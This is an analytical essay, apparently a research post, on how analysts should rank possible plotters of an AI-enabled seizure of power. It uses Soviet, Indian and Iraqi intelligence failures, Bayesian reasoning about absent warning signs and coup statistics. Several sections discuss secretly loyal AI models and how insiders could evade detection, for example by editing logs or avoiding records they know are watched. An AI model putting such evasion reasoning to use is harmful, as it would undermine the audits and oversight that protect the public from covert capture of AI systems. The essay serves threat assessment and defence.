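In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It had already decided to expand its own programme. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, dates the secret decree ordering the expansion to 1971 and the founding of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian cover, to 1973. Biopreparat was officially the state pharmaceutical agency, but Alibek, its former first deputy chief, writes in *Biohazard* that its main job was to develop and produce weapons from the most dangerous viruses, toxins and bacteria. Many of its sites also made real medicines and veterinary products, so the cover story was partly true. About 65,000 people worked on the weapons programme, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat.

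The managers also deceived their own staff. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. At the first, new scientists thought they had taken ordinary research jobs. At the second, officials told them that the work was a defence against an aggressive American programme. At the third, they learned that their work was offensive, and at the fourth, they heard about particular weapons. A defector from the second level could therefore have sincerely told Western intelligence that the Soviet Union was only defending itself.

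In 1969, the CIA judged that the Soviet Union had some ability to retaliate with biological weapons but that political considerations weighed heavily against using them first. British and American officials continued to assume that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones. Evidence against this assumption included an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in April 1979, which killed dozens of people downwind. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. By March 1980, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four informants, including a doctor who knew of symptoms that contaminated meat could not explain.

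Later American reports identified at least seven military sites, but Doug MacEachin, who was in charge of arms control at the CIA, said that such estimates had never been very credible because they went beyond the evidence. He had some reason to be cautious, because nothing about the outside of the main buildings at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan revealed the huge anthrax factory inside.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. In *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman (2010) uses Kremlin papers to document the Soviet response. In December 1989, officials decided to keep claiming that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. The next month, the defence minister objected even to exchanging information with the Americans, because it would contradict everything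 the government had said before. The foreign minister's talking points for an August meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman also concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and that Gorbachev received a very selective account. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

Smithson blames limited thinking and groupthink in Western agencies, which missed some signs and discounted others. Disbelief continued even after the secrecy ended. When Alibek defected in 1992 and described pathogens that Soviet scientists had engineered to resist known medicines, an American army scientist called his account "sheer fantasy".

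Western analysts underrated the vast Soviet biological weapons programme, but their Soviet counterparts made the opposite mistake and worried about an American programme that no longer existed. President Nixon had ended it in November 1969, but Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that Soviet weapons scientists had to attend KGB briefings that described it as still running. American deception may have encouraged this belief. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises research by Leitenberg and Zilinskas on a late-1960s disinformation campaign in which the United States falsely implied that it had a clandestine programme.

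Biopreparat is good evidence that hidden means can stay underrated for years, even when tens of thousands of people are involved. But the programme belonged to the Soviet Union, which was already at the top of Western threat lists, and it was protected by closed cities and the KGB, which a faction inside an AI company would not have.

### India, May 1998

India tested nuclear weapons at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, on 11 and 13 May 1998. An American official close to the CIA said, "We had zero warning" (Gertz, 1998, *India blasts take U.S. intelligence by surprise*).

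The United States had helped teach India what to hide. In 1995, American satellites photographed preparations for a nuclear test at the same site, and that December the US ambassador, Frank Wisner, took the pictures to an Indian official to argue against the test. Live History India's *India's Nuclear Journey* reports that he hugged the photographs and refused to hand them over. But the Indians had seen them and now knew something about what the satellites could detect.

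India hid its next preparations much better, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Anyone can compute when a spy satellite will pass over a given place, and an Indian expert quoted in The Week (2018) says the essential thing was to keep activity at the site to a minimum. EurAsian Times adds that work at a missile range in Chandipur, on the other side of the country, drew the satellites away from Pokhran, and that the government was publicly denying any plan to go nuclear. EurAsian Times calls the missile work a brilliant deception, though it could also have been a coincidence.

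India's concealment was imperfect. The National Security Archive says satellite images could have given early warning, but nobody analysed them in time. Jeffrey Richelson, who collected the American documents on India's programme, told DNA India that the surprise was partly a failure of American intelligence and partly a success of Indian security. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, gives more of the credit to Indian intelligence.

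The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* blames analysts and policy officials throughout the government. Retired Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the CIA's inquiry, also faulted them for assuming that India's new governing party would behave as Americans would in its place.

India's 1998 nuclear tests surprised American intelligence agencies, even though they knew India could build a bomb. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*, shows that the agencies had tracked India's nuclear potential since the 1950s. Onmanorama (2018) quotes the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, who wrote that the agency knew India and Pakistan had "nuclear desires, intent and capabilities". A ranking of countries likely to test a bomb would have put India near the top, but it would not have revealed the preparations for the tests.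 Analysts could likewise rank a head of state as the person most likely to seize power and still miss what he is preparing.

### Iraq, 2002–2003

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making them, and probably had chemical weapons, perhaps as much as 500 tonnes. The *Case Study* in the presidential WMD Commission's March 2005 report says these judgements "were all wrong". After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons stockpile and no substantial chemical weapons stockpile.

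Before this overestimate, analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. In November 1990, they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a coordinated programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. Iraq also hid its biological programme from United Nations inspectors. Smithson writes that it secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but didn't admit until 1995 that it had ever produced biological agents.

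Analysts therefore had good reason to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons again. The commission faults them for turning that suspicion into a presumption, not for the suspicion itself. They began to look for proof that Iraq did not have the weapons, and some treated contrary evidence as a sign of further concealment.

The clearest example is Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they exactly matched the dimensions and material of the tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story. The commission writes that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved", because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour. Investigators later concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

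The analysts also relied on bad sources. Nearly all the information on mobile biological laboratories came from one man, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. CIA analysts trusted him too much because his story matched what they already believed. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed their judgements.

Better access might not have settled whether Iraq had the weapons. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy stocks and stop nuclear work, so a senior Iraqi could have sincerely told a foreign spy that the weapons existed. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors found none before the invasion but could not account for some of the old stocks.

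The same agencies underrated al-Qaeda. The WMD Commission's *The Changing Proliferation Threat and the Intelligence Response* says that they suspected the group of wanting biological weapons but did not know how ambitious its work in Afghanistan was. That they overrated Saddam Hussein while underrating a less visible group fits the idea that hidden actors rank too low. But they overrated Saddam largely because they thought he was good at hiding things. An analyst who reasoned the same way could put a covert faction at the top of a threat ranking because nobody had found it.

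### Equipment and intention

A motive can be harder to discover than a weapon because it needs no factory, budget or staff. Analysts could measure Iraq's aluminum tubes, but they were wrong about what Iraq wanted the tubes for. Training a secretly loyal AI system would use computing power and probably leave records, but a person can want such a system for years without doing anything about it.

People reveal what they want through what they say, write and risk, but they are less likely to do so when the truth would hurt them. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone. Millions of people had gone along with regimes they disliked, and observers mistook their obedience for support.

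Smithson interviewed more than a hundred scientists from the Soviet weapons laboratories and writes that many objected to the work on grounds of conscience but thought they could not leave without extreme consequences. One vomited within minutes of learning what the research was for. An outsider who judged these scientists by their attendance and output would have thought them willing.

An observer learns little from an officer's declaration of loyalty when admitting disloyalty is punished. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of an army's officers are disloyal. If they can safely admit it and half of them do, an officer who declares himself loyal has a 2.6% chance of being disloyal. If the penalty is prison and only one disloyal officer in a hundred admits it, the chance is 4.95%, almost the same as the 5% before he declared anything.

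Kuran also explained how hidden opposition can appear suddenly. In his account, each person joins in only after seeing a certain amount of open opposition, which is his threshold. Imagine ten officers, one of whom will rebel alone. Two more will each join once they see two rebels, and the other seven need to see three, four, five, six, seven, eight and ten. The first officer rebels and nobody follows. Now suppose that one of the two officers waiting for two rebels becomes slightly angrier and needs to see only one. He joins the first, the officer still waiting for two joins them, and the revolt spreads until nine of the ten have joined. The only difference is a change in one officer's private feelings, which an observer could not have seen.

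Preference falsification makes a plot harder to detect but also harder to organise. Where everyone professes loyalty, members of a covert faction have trouble finding one another, since each approach to a possible recruit could end in betrayal. A president planning a coup has the same problem with his generals.

AI companies can dismiss their staff but can't imprison them, so employees' public opinions are probably better evidence of what they really think than Soviet scientists' were. But they are good evidence only of ordinary disagreement, because an engineer who openly criticises the chief executive would still have strong reason to hide a plan to build a secret loyalty into an AI model, however tolerant the company is.

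### Motives that form late

In August 1995, Hussein Kamal, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and probably the second most powerful man in Iraq, fled to Jordan with some of the country's weapons secrets. Some coup leaders also seemed loyal until they acted. In such cases, outsiders cannot tell from a man's earlier behaviour whether he had hidden his disloyalty for years or had only recently turned disloyal.

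An investigator trying to prevent a coup has some chance of finding a concealed motive, because it already exists. The plotter may have confided in a friend, kept a diary or sent a careless message. If the motive forms only when an opportunity appears, more surveillance beforehand would not find it.

Governments can also decide late. In 1968, Soviet troops spent most of the summer on exercises near the Czechoslovak border. Daniel and Herbig describe the invasion as a last-minute decision. The exercises let Soviet leaders prepare for it without committing themselves, and would have let them back down without embarrassment. A spy who had read every file in Moscow that July could have reported only the preparations, because the leaders had not yet decided to invade.

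Screening has the same limit. Suppose a perfect test admits only people with no wish to seize power, and each person who passes has a 1% chance per year of developing one. After eight years in the job, the chance that a given person has developed the wish is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%. The 1% rate is invented, but the initially moderate power-seeker whom Davidson and colleagues describe would pass such a test.

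A motive that forms late is more dangerous in some actors than in others. A head of state or chief executive already has the means to seize power, so he can act soon after deciding to. An engineer who can alter a model unsupervised is in a similar position. A covert faction usually has to recruit people and gain access first, and its members need a motive before they begin. Late motives are therefore a reason to rank people by their position and access, as Davidson and colleagues do, even if nothing suggests that they want power. Such a ranking favours visible leaders over covert factions, but it also raises the few insiders whose access is as good as a leader's. Analysts can also watch for events that might create a motive, such as a national emergency or a decision to give three people sole control of a company's strongest model.

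## What the absence of warning signs proves

An analyst who ranks possible plotters will have found no sign of a plot for nearly all of them. How much that should reassure her depends on how likely she would have been to notice one. Reporters, rivals and legislators watch a president every day, but few people outside an intelligence agency could name its deputy directors.

### How much a silence should count

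Let p be the analyst's prior probability, the chance she gave a plot before she looked for signs. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a real plot would produce a sign she notices. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that she would see such a sign when there is no plot, perhaps because an engineer deleted a log by mistake.

She can find nothing in two ways. Either there is a plot and she missed it, which has probability p(1 − d), or there is no plot and nothing set off a false alarm, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, the chance of a plot after silence is the probability of a missed plot divided by the total probability of finding nothing:

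P(plot | no sign) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a chief executive and a covert faction the same 5% prior and the same 5% false-alarm rate. She has an 80% chance of noticing a plot by the chief executive but only a 10% chance of noticing one by the faction. After she finds nothing on either, the chances are

chief executive: (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

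covert faction: (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 4.7%

If she reads the two silences alike and marks both actors down to 1.1%, she underrates the faction about fourfold.

Repeating the search helps less than one might expect. If she searches once a year, with an independent 10% chance of catching the faction each time, ten years of finding nothing lower its chance to about 3.0%, still well above the chief executive's chance after one such year. Even this probably overstates the drop, because the searches are unlikely to be independent. If the members only meet in person and she only reads email, she will miss them in the tenth year for the same reason as in the first.

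The faction ranks higher here because both actors started with a 5% probability of plotting. If the analyst had good reason to start the chief executive at 20%, the absence of warning signs would lower his probability to 5.0%, slightly above the faction's. With these detection rates, a visible leader therefore still ranks above a hidden faction if his starting probability was about four times as high.

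A famous person's intentions can also be hard to judge, as with the president who wants the army's robots to obey him. If 80% of plotting presidents and 60% of innocent ones would make that demand, then not making it lowers the probability that a president is plotting from 5% to only 2.6%. The absence of warning signs is also evidence only about plots that already exist, so a forecast has to add the chance that a motive forms later.

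### The argument over absent evidence

Many people would say that silence proves nothing because "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", but the man credited with that saying argued from absent evidence himself. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, traces the saying to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell denied that the sea had once covered the land, because it would have left traces in "innumerable localities".

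Taken literally, the saying is false. Sober (2009), in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*, shows that if finding something would make a hypothesis more likely, searching and not finding it must make the hypothesis at least slightly less likely. In the notation above, whenever d is greater than f, 1 − d is smaller than 1 − f. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls this the "risk principle", under which a test can confirm a hypothesis only if it could also count against it.

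Sober thinks the saying survives because the absence of evidence often has only a tiny effect, and when a difference is small "it often seems harmless to say that it makes no difference". That fits the covert faction, whose chance fell only from 5% to 4.7% when no warning signs appeared, but not the chief executive, whose chance fell by more than three quarters.

The proof also has conditions, which *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) explains with the example of a bear near a cabin. Normally, snow without tracks is evidence that no bear has visited. But if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up bear tracks, clean snow is just as likely with a bear as without one, so it isn't evidence either way. Not having seen tracks also isn't evidence if you never looked outside. Both problems affect threat rankings. An insider who can edit the logs can hide warning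 signs as the friend hides tracks, and if no one has investigated a faction, the lack of warning signs isn't evidence that it poses no threat.

Strevens accepts the proof but doubts that it helps much, because people can't agree on how strong the evidence is. His example is an expedition looking for a fossil of an animal that may never have existed. Everyone agrees that the expedition will find no fossil if the animal never existed. If it did exist, the chance of finding nothing depends on where it lived, how often its remains fossilised and whether the expedition dug in the right place. Scientists can reasonably disagree about all of these. They will agree that finding nothing is evidence against the animal's existence, but not on whether the animal probably never existed or the expedition just hasn't dug enough. They wouldn't have this disagreement about a discovered fossil, because an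 animal that never existed can't leave one.

Experts can also disagree about d, the chance that a hidden faction would be detected if it existed. One security expert might think that any faction inside an AI company would leave traces in the training records, and put d at 80%. Another might think its members would know which records to avoid, and put it at 10%. If both started with a 5% probability that a faction existed, finding no warning signs would lower it to 1.1% for the first expert and 4.7% for the second. This is a bigger problem for threat rankings than for fossils, because a faction can study the search and adapt to it. Finding a warning sign would prove there was a plot only if the sign had no innocent explanation, as with a signed order or a recording.

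How much an analyst can infer from a lack of warning signs therefore depends on what traces she expects. The philosopher Efraim Wallach, whose work Brewer discusses, argues that archaeologists can draw conclusions from absence because human settlements leave many durable, easily recognised remains. A large training run is somewhat like a settlement in this respect, but a private wish to rule is not, so a clean audit is much stronger evidence that nobody has trained a secretly loyal model than that nobody wants one.

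Brewer thinks missing evidence can be worth taking seriously even when nobody strongly expects to find any. His example is a dispute about when the Earth's plates began to move. Some rocks that may form only where plates collide are almost entirely missing from the older geological record. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the plates were not moving then, while others reply that erosion destroyed the rocks. Stern answers that erosion would have affected different rocks differently, yet their frequencies rise and fall together. He also argues that if evidence survived from before and after a period, it should have survived from the period itself. Critics can object that something unusual might have happened during that period, but they now have a specific claim to investigate.

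An analyst could apply Stern's second argument to an AI company's records. If the January and March logs show the usual number of harmless mistakes and the February log shows none, somebody may have edited it. If all three show about the usual number, she has some reason to think the absence of warning signs in February is genuine. This comparison doesn't remove Strevens's objection, but it gives the two security experts records to check as well as each other's intuitions.

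### Why a blank is not a zero

Analysts may also score actors in a table, with a row for each actor and columns for means, motive and opportunity. Some cells will be blank for low-visibility actors, and how analysts should treat a blank depends on why it is there. If a clerk accidentally ruins a few survey forms, the rest still represent the population. But if rich people refuse to state their income, the average of the answers will be too low, however many forms come back. Statisticians call such values "missing not at random", because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself.

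Information about hidden actors is often missing because of what it would reveal. An agency has more reason to classify a hacking tool that works than one that doesn't, and an engineer who wants power has more reason than her colleagues to keep quiet about her ambitions. But secrecy doesn't always hide a serious threat. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq's secrecy hid the fact that its stocks of banned weapons no longer existed.

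Suppose an analyst gives a chief executive 7 out of 10 for means, 3 for motive and 6 for opportunity, a total of 16. She gives an intelligence agency 3 for motive and 6 for opportunity but has no idea of its means. If she leaves that cell empty and adds up the row, the agency gets 9, which assumes that an organisation that employs professional hackers has no means. If she multiplies the scores instead, the empty cell counts as zero and so does the agency's danger. She could fill in the visible actors' average score for means, but that assumes hidden actors resemble visible ones. She knows only that the agency's total lies between 9 and 19, so it could rank above or below the chief executive.

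A faction that nobody has discovered is a worse problem than a known faction with missing data, because it has no row in the table. Statisticians call data censored when they know a case exists but can't see its exact value, and truncated when the whole case is missing. An analyst who sees a blank cell knows that she lacks something, but a table with a missing row can look complete.

### Twenty-five leaders and two thousand insiders

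A table with one row per person also doesn't show how many people are in each class. In the earlier example, 1,000 engineers ranked ahead of one chief executive because there were more of them.

Banerjee's May 2026 post on secretly loyal AIs gives a rough size for each class of possible principals, the actors such an AI might serve. He counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in adversarial states, the United States and allied governments, and the leaders of AI companies. Including all the technical insiders with access to training systems adds perhaps 500 to 2,000 low-priority ones. He uses the count to argue that defenders could test a model for loyalty to each candidate in turn.

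Suppose that each of the 25 leaders has a 1 in 100 chance of attempting to seize power, that each of 2,000 insiders has a 1 in 10,000 chance, and that they all decide independently. These chances are invented. The chance of at least one attempt is then

leaders: 1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 22%

insiders: 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Any given leader is 100 times as likely as any given insider to try, yet the two classes are almost equally likely to produce an attempt. With 500 insiders, however, the probability for their class would be only about 5%, so the comparison depends heavily on which end of Banerjee's range is right.

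Differences in means can restore the original order. If a leader's attempt succeeds 20% of the time and an insider's 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998²⁵, or about 4.9%, for the leaders and 1 − 0.999998²⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.4%, for the insiders. To match the leaders' chance, the insiders' attempts would need to succeed about 25% of the time, more often than the leaders' own attempts do. This is the best numerical case for the usual ranking, even though the insiders attempt nearly as many takeovers.

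The absence of warning signs changes the figures again. Suppose that any attempts are already under way, that the analyst would notice 80% of leaders' plots and 10% of insiders' plots, that there are no false alarms, and that she finds no sign of a plot.

| | 25 leaders | 2,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt, before looking | 22% | 18% |
| At least one attempt, after silence | 4.9% | 16% |
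| At least one success, before looking | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| At least one success, after silence | 1.0% | 0.4% |

If no warning signs have appeared, an attempt is about three times as likely to come from the insiders as from the leaders. A successful attempt is still more likely to come from the leaders, but their advantage has shrunk from about twelvefold to a little under threefold. An analyst who ignored both class size and detection probability would correctly rank the leaders as the more likely source of a successful attempt, but would greatly exaggerate the gap.

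The assumption that people act independently also matters. Members of a covert faction decide together, so ten engineers in one faction count as one attempt rather than ten, though that attempt is probably more likely to succeed. Conversely, a national emergency could prompt several unconnected people to act at once. Banerjee's list also covers only people an outsider could in principle name. If an engineer makes a model secretly loyal to a friend outside the company, testing it for loyalty to every employee and official would miss this.

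### When silence looks sinister

Some people go further and treat silence as proof of a well-hidden plot. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) gives an example in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. Earl Warren, California's attorney general, testified to a congressional committee in February 1942. When a questioner pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He said it convinced him that a fifth column, a secret group helping the enemy from within, was timing its attack as Japan had timed Pearl Harbor.

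Yudkowsky answers that a fifth column might well hold back, but that a fifth column that doesn't exist is even surer to commit no sabotage. Warren's probability before looking should also have been a weighted average of what he would believe after sabotage and what he would believe after silence:

P(plot) = P(plot | sign) × P(sign) + P(plot | no sign) × P(no sign)

Your confidence in a claim before you look for evidence should equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The possible results therefore can't all raise it. If the absence of sabotage made Warren more confident that there was a fifth column, sabotage should have made him less confident, which he would hardly have accepted.

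The absence of warning signs makes a plot more likely only if plotters give off fewer signs than innocent people do. An insider who knows what the security team looks for might avoid every suspicious act, while honest but careless colleagues keep setting off alarms. But the effect is usually small. If the prior probability of a plot is 5% and innocent people set off alarms 5% of the time, silence raises the probability to only 5.2%, even if plotters never set off an alarm. For silence to raise it to 50%, innocent people would have to set off alarms about 95% of the time.

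Several readers who commented on Yudkowsky's essay defended Warren by separating an impatient fifth column, which commits sabotage whenever it can, from a patient one, which waits. Suppose the prior probability is 10% for each kind and 80% for no fifth column, and that the chance of seeing no sabotage is 20% if there is an impatient group and 95% otherwise. Seeing no sabotage then lowers the probability of an impatient group to 2.3% and raises that of a patient one to 10.9%. Warren could therefore have been right that any fifth column was probably biding its time. But the total probability that one existed would have fallen from 20% to about 13%, and even if only the patient kind could do serious harm, the danger would have grown by less than a tenth. This could justify guarding against a different kind of attack, but it is a very poor reason to become convinced that one is coming.

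Two days before Warren testified, President Roosevelt had signed the order that the army used to remove more than 100,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast. A federal commission reviewed the decision about forty years later. The chapter *Executive Order 9066* in its report, *Personal Justice Denied*, says that the government's intelligence sources saw only a very limited risk and that none recommended mass removal. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, believed that about 3% of this group might act as saboteurs or spies and that the authorities could identify them individually. The report also quotes the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, who said the demand for removal was based on "public and political pressure rather than on factual data".

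The suspicion also fell on the wrong people. Hoover and Ringle knew that Japan had used white agents for espionage, and a British intelligence officer in California warned that removing the Japanese would leave that danger in place. Belief in a hidden enemy led the public to suspect a group they could recognise by sight. Critics of leader-heavy rankings worry about the same error. Someone who concludes from silence that AI companies must contain a covert faction could also make it, by suspecting whichever employees are foreign or unpopular.

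Yet the commission conceded that "there may always be another, undiscovered ring of spies", and no formula can rule one out. If a plot gives off no more signs than an innocent actor does, d equals f and the chance of a plot after silence is still p. Two people who start at 1% and 20% will stay there however long the silence lasts. They can only argue about the prior, using other evidence, such as how often people in similar positions have seized power before.

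## How often power was seized by people few were watching

Coups are the closest historical parallel to an AI-enabled seizure of power, and political scientists have counted hundreds of them. These counts can supply a base rate, which is how often something happens across a class of cases, setting aside evidence specific to any one of them. Several datasets record what position the plotters held, but none measures how closely they were watched, so an analyst has to infer that from rank and individual cases.

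### Success by rank

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He sorted them by the plotters' place in the military. Generals usually lead attempts from the top, majors and colonels lead those from the middle, and captains, sergeants and ordinary soldiers lead those from the bottom. Plotters from the middle and bottom made 197 attempts, 42% of the total. Singh found that the chance of success rises with the rank of the ringleaders, according to Orbach's 2017 review of the book, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

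*Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 successful and failed military coups by whether the leader belonged to the political elite, for example as defence minister, chief of staff or member of a ruling junta. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and outsiders in 29%. But outsiders made 286 of the attempts, so they led about 83 of the 229 successful coups, or 36%, which an analyst watching only the elite would have missed.

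| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Attempts from below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh | 1950–2000 | 471 | 238 | 197 (middle and bottom ranks) |
| De Bruin | 1950–2017 | 409 | 207 | 189 (colonels and below) |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 1950–2017 | 477 | 229 | 286 (outside the political elite) |

Outsiders have led a growing share of attempts. They led 36 of the 54 attempts between 2000 and 2017, and several of the African coups since then. Colonels took power in Mali in 2020 and Guinea in 2021, and a 34-year-old captain, Ibrahim Traoré, did so in Burkina Faso in 2022. In Niger and Gabon, however, generals who commanded the president's own guard seized power in 2023.

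Comparing individuals instead of classes changes the order, as it did with the chief executive and the engineers. If a typical army had 30 officers in the political elite and 3,000 outside it (invented numbers), each elite officer would be about 67 times as likely as each outsider to lead an attempt, and about 176 times as likely to lead a successful one. An agency that can watch only a few people should therefore watch the elite.

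Generals' success is a little surprising, because colonels and majors usually command the fighting units. Singh's explanation is that a coup is mainly a coordination problem. Few soldiers want to fight their own army, so each tries to guess which side the others will join. The plotters win if they can convince everyone that they have already won. In his interview with Filan, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which a plotter calls the top commanders to a meeting, announces that they all support the coup, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement. Davidson thinks a tenth of the army could be enough to carry out a coup if the other nine tenths never discover that they all oppose it.

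In February 1936, a group of Japanese lieutenants and captains led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo, killed several political and military leaders and occupied much of the district. Orbach writes that the rebel officers became almost paralysed whenever they met senior officers. After the emperor ordered the generals to put the revolt down, those who had sympathised with the rebels withdrew their support, and the revolt collapsed within days.

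Orbach uses the same episode to criticise Singh, who thought that ideology and civilians matter little once a coup has begun. The emperor's word decided the outcome because the rebels thought he was divine. Orbach also objects that Singh's figures begin in 1950 and that seven of his eight detailed case studies come from Ghana. These are good reasons to doubt how far the explanation extends, but they cast less doubt on the pattern itself, which Albrecht and colleagues also found after classifying plotters differently and adding 17 years of data.

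### Why rank is a poor guide to visibility

Rank is an unreliable guide to how well known an officer is. Many developing countries promoted so many officers that they had far more generals than important jobs for them. Albrecht and colleagues found that 49 of the coups they attributed to outsiders had a general among the plotters, and that 40 of those they attributed to the elite had none.

Egypt shows that military rank can be a poor guide to power. General Naguib took part in the 1952 coup, but Colonel Nasser led it, so anyone who looked only for the most senior officer would have picked the wrong leader. Two years later, Nasser pushed Naguib aside. Nasser was still a colonel but now belonged to the ruling junta, so Albrecht and colleagues count the 1952 coup as the work of outsiders and the 1954 coup as the work of the elite.

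A rank also means different things in different armies. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups and coup attempts between 1950 and 2020. Senior officers were the largest group, but a substantial share of leaders came from the middle and lower ranks. *The Military and Autocratic Regime Crises* (Eschenauer-Engler, 2023), the dissertation that includes this work, gives the example of Mauritania, where colonels and lieutenant colonels staged all six coups between 1978 and 2005. Colonel had long been the highest rank in Mauritania's army, so these officers were more senior than their titles suggest. Adjusting for such differences between armies moved 25 coups, about 5% of the total, into the senior group.

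The most widely used coup dataset, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), counts coups by any elite within the state, civilian or military. It does not record who led each coup, so it can't show how often the leaders were people few were watching. Later researchers, including Chin, Carter and Wright in *The Varieties of Coups D’état* (2021), built their own datasets partly to record who the leaders were. Chin and colleagues also separate coups that replace a leader from those that replace the whole ruling group.

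Even a dataset that names coup leaders will tend to name the visible ones. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre define a coup's leaders by what they do in public on the day, such as announcing the takeover on the radio or leading troops to the palace. They acknowledge that they can't identify officers who helped in secret. When it is unclear who led a successful coup, the Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) counts the new head of government as the leader. If a covert faction installed a popular general, the dataset would then name him as the leader.

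Visibility also depends on who is looking, since the public, the president and a foreign intelligence agency may each know different things about the same officer. Four well-documented coups show how much this can matter.

### Libya, 1969

Muammar Gaddafi, then a 27-year-old captain, is the clearest example of a man few people were watching. On 1 September 1969, while King Idris was abroad for medical treatment, his group of about 70 young officers and enlisted men seized power in Libya. According to the Library of Congress's history of the country, most of them came from the army's signal corps, and they took control within two hours of starting in Benghazi.

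The king's government had worried about the army for years and kept a separate security force as a counterweight. Within the army, suspicion fell on senior officers, especially Colonel Abdul Aziz al-Shalhi, whose family was close to the king. When the coup began, many Libyans and foreign diplomats assumed he was behind it. This mistake probably helped the plotters, since officers who think their superiors have taken over have little reason to resist.

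The new rulers stayed anonymous for days. On 8 September, they announced that they had promoted Gaddafi to colonel and put him in charge of the armed forces. They refused to name the other members of their council until January 1970, so foreign governments had to decide whether to recognise the regime without knowing who most of its leaders were.

Libya is strong evidence that an obscure group can take a whole country, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, because the monarchy was unusually fragile. Hardly anyone fought for it, so a few plotters were enough. They would have had a much harder time against a government that its soldiers, courts and civil servants wanted to keep.

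### Chile, 1973

Chile's President Salvador Allende knew a great deal about General Augusto Pinochet, who overthrew him. On 23 August 1973, Allende appointed Pinochet commander-in-chief of the army after the outgoing commander, Carlos Prats, recommended him as a loyal professional. Nineteen days later, the armed forces attacked the presidential palace, and Allende died inside.

A coup attempt that year would have surprised few people in Chile. In June, Lieutenant Colonel Roberto Souper had sent tanks to the palace, and loyal troops, with Pinochet's help, had defeated him within hours. Admiral José Toribio Merino, the air force general Gustavo Leigh and several army generals then planned the September coup. Pinochet later claimed he had long been preparing it, but most historians think he committed to it only in the last few days. On 9 September, he signed a note Merino had sent him that day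 asking for his agreement.

Pinochet's office was as visible as any in the army, but Allende misjudged his motive. American intelligence had some evidence about Pinochet that Allende either lacked or did not believe. In a declassified CIA cable from September 1972, an informant said Pinochet thought Allende would have to step down or be eliminated. The CIA told Congress in a 2000 report that it had known about the military's plotting and had collected intelligence from some of the plotters.

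An analyst who ranked people by the powers of their office would have put the army's commander near the top, whoever he was. Allende relied on Pinochet's reputation when he appointed him to that office. The two Chilean attempts also fit the statistics. A lieutenant colonel with tanks failed in June, and the heads of the army, navy and air force succeeded together in September.

### South Korea, 1979

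South Korea is a closer example than Chile of the kind of covert faction that worries critics of leader-heavy rankings. On 26 October 1979, Kim Jae-gyu, head of the country's main intelligence agency, shot President Park Chung-hee dead at a private dinner. General Jeong Seung-hwa, the army's chief of staff, took charge of martial law. Politicians and diplomats watched him, as well as the acting president and the civilian leaders who hoped for an election.

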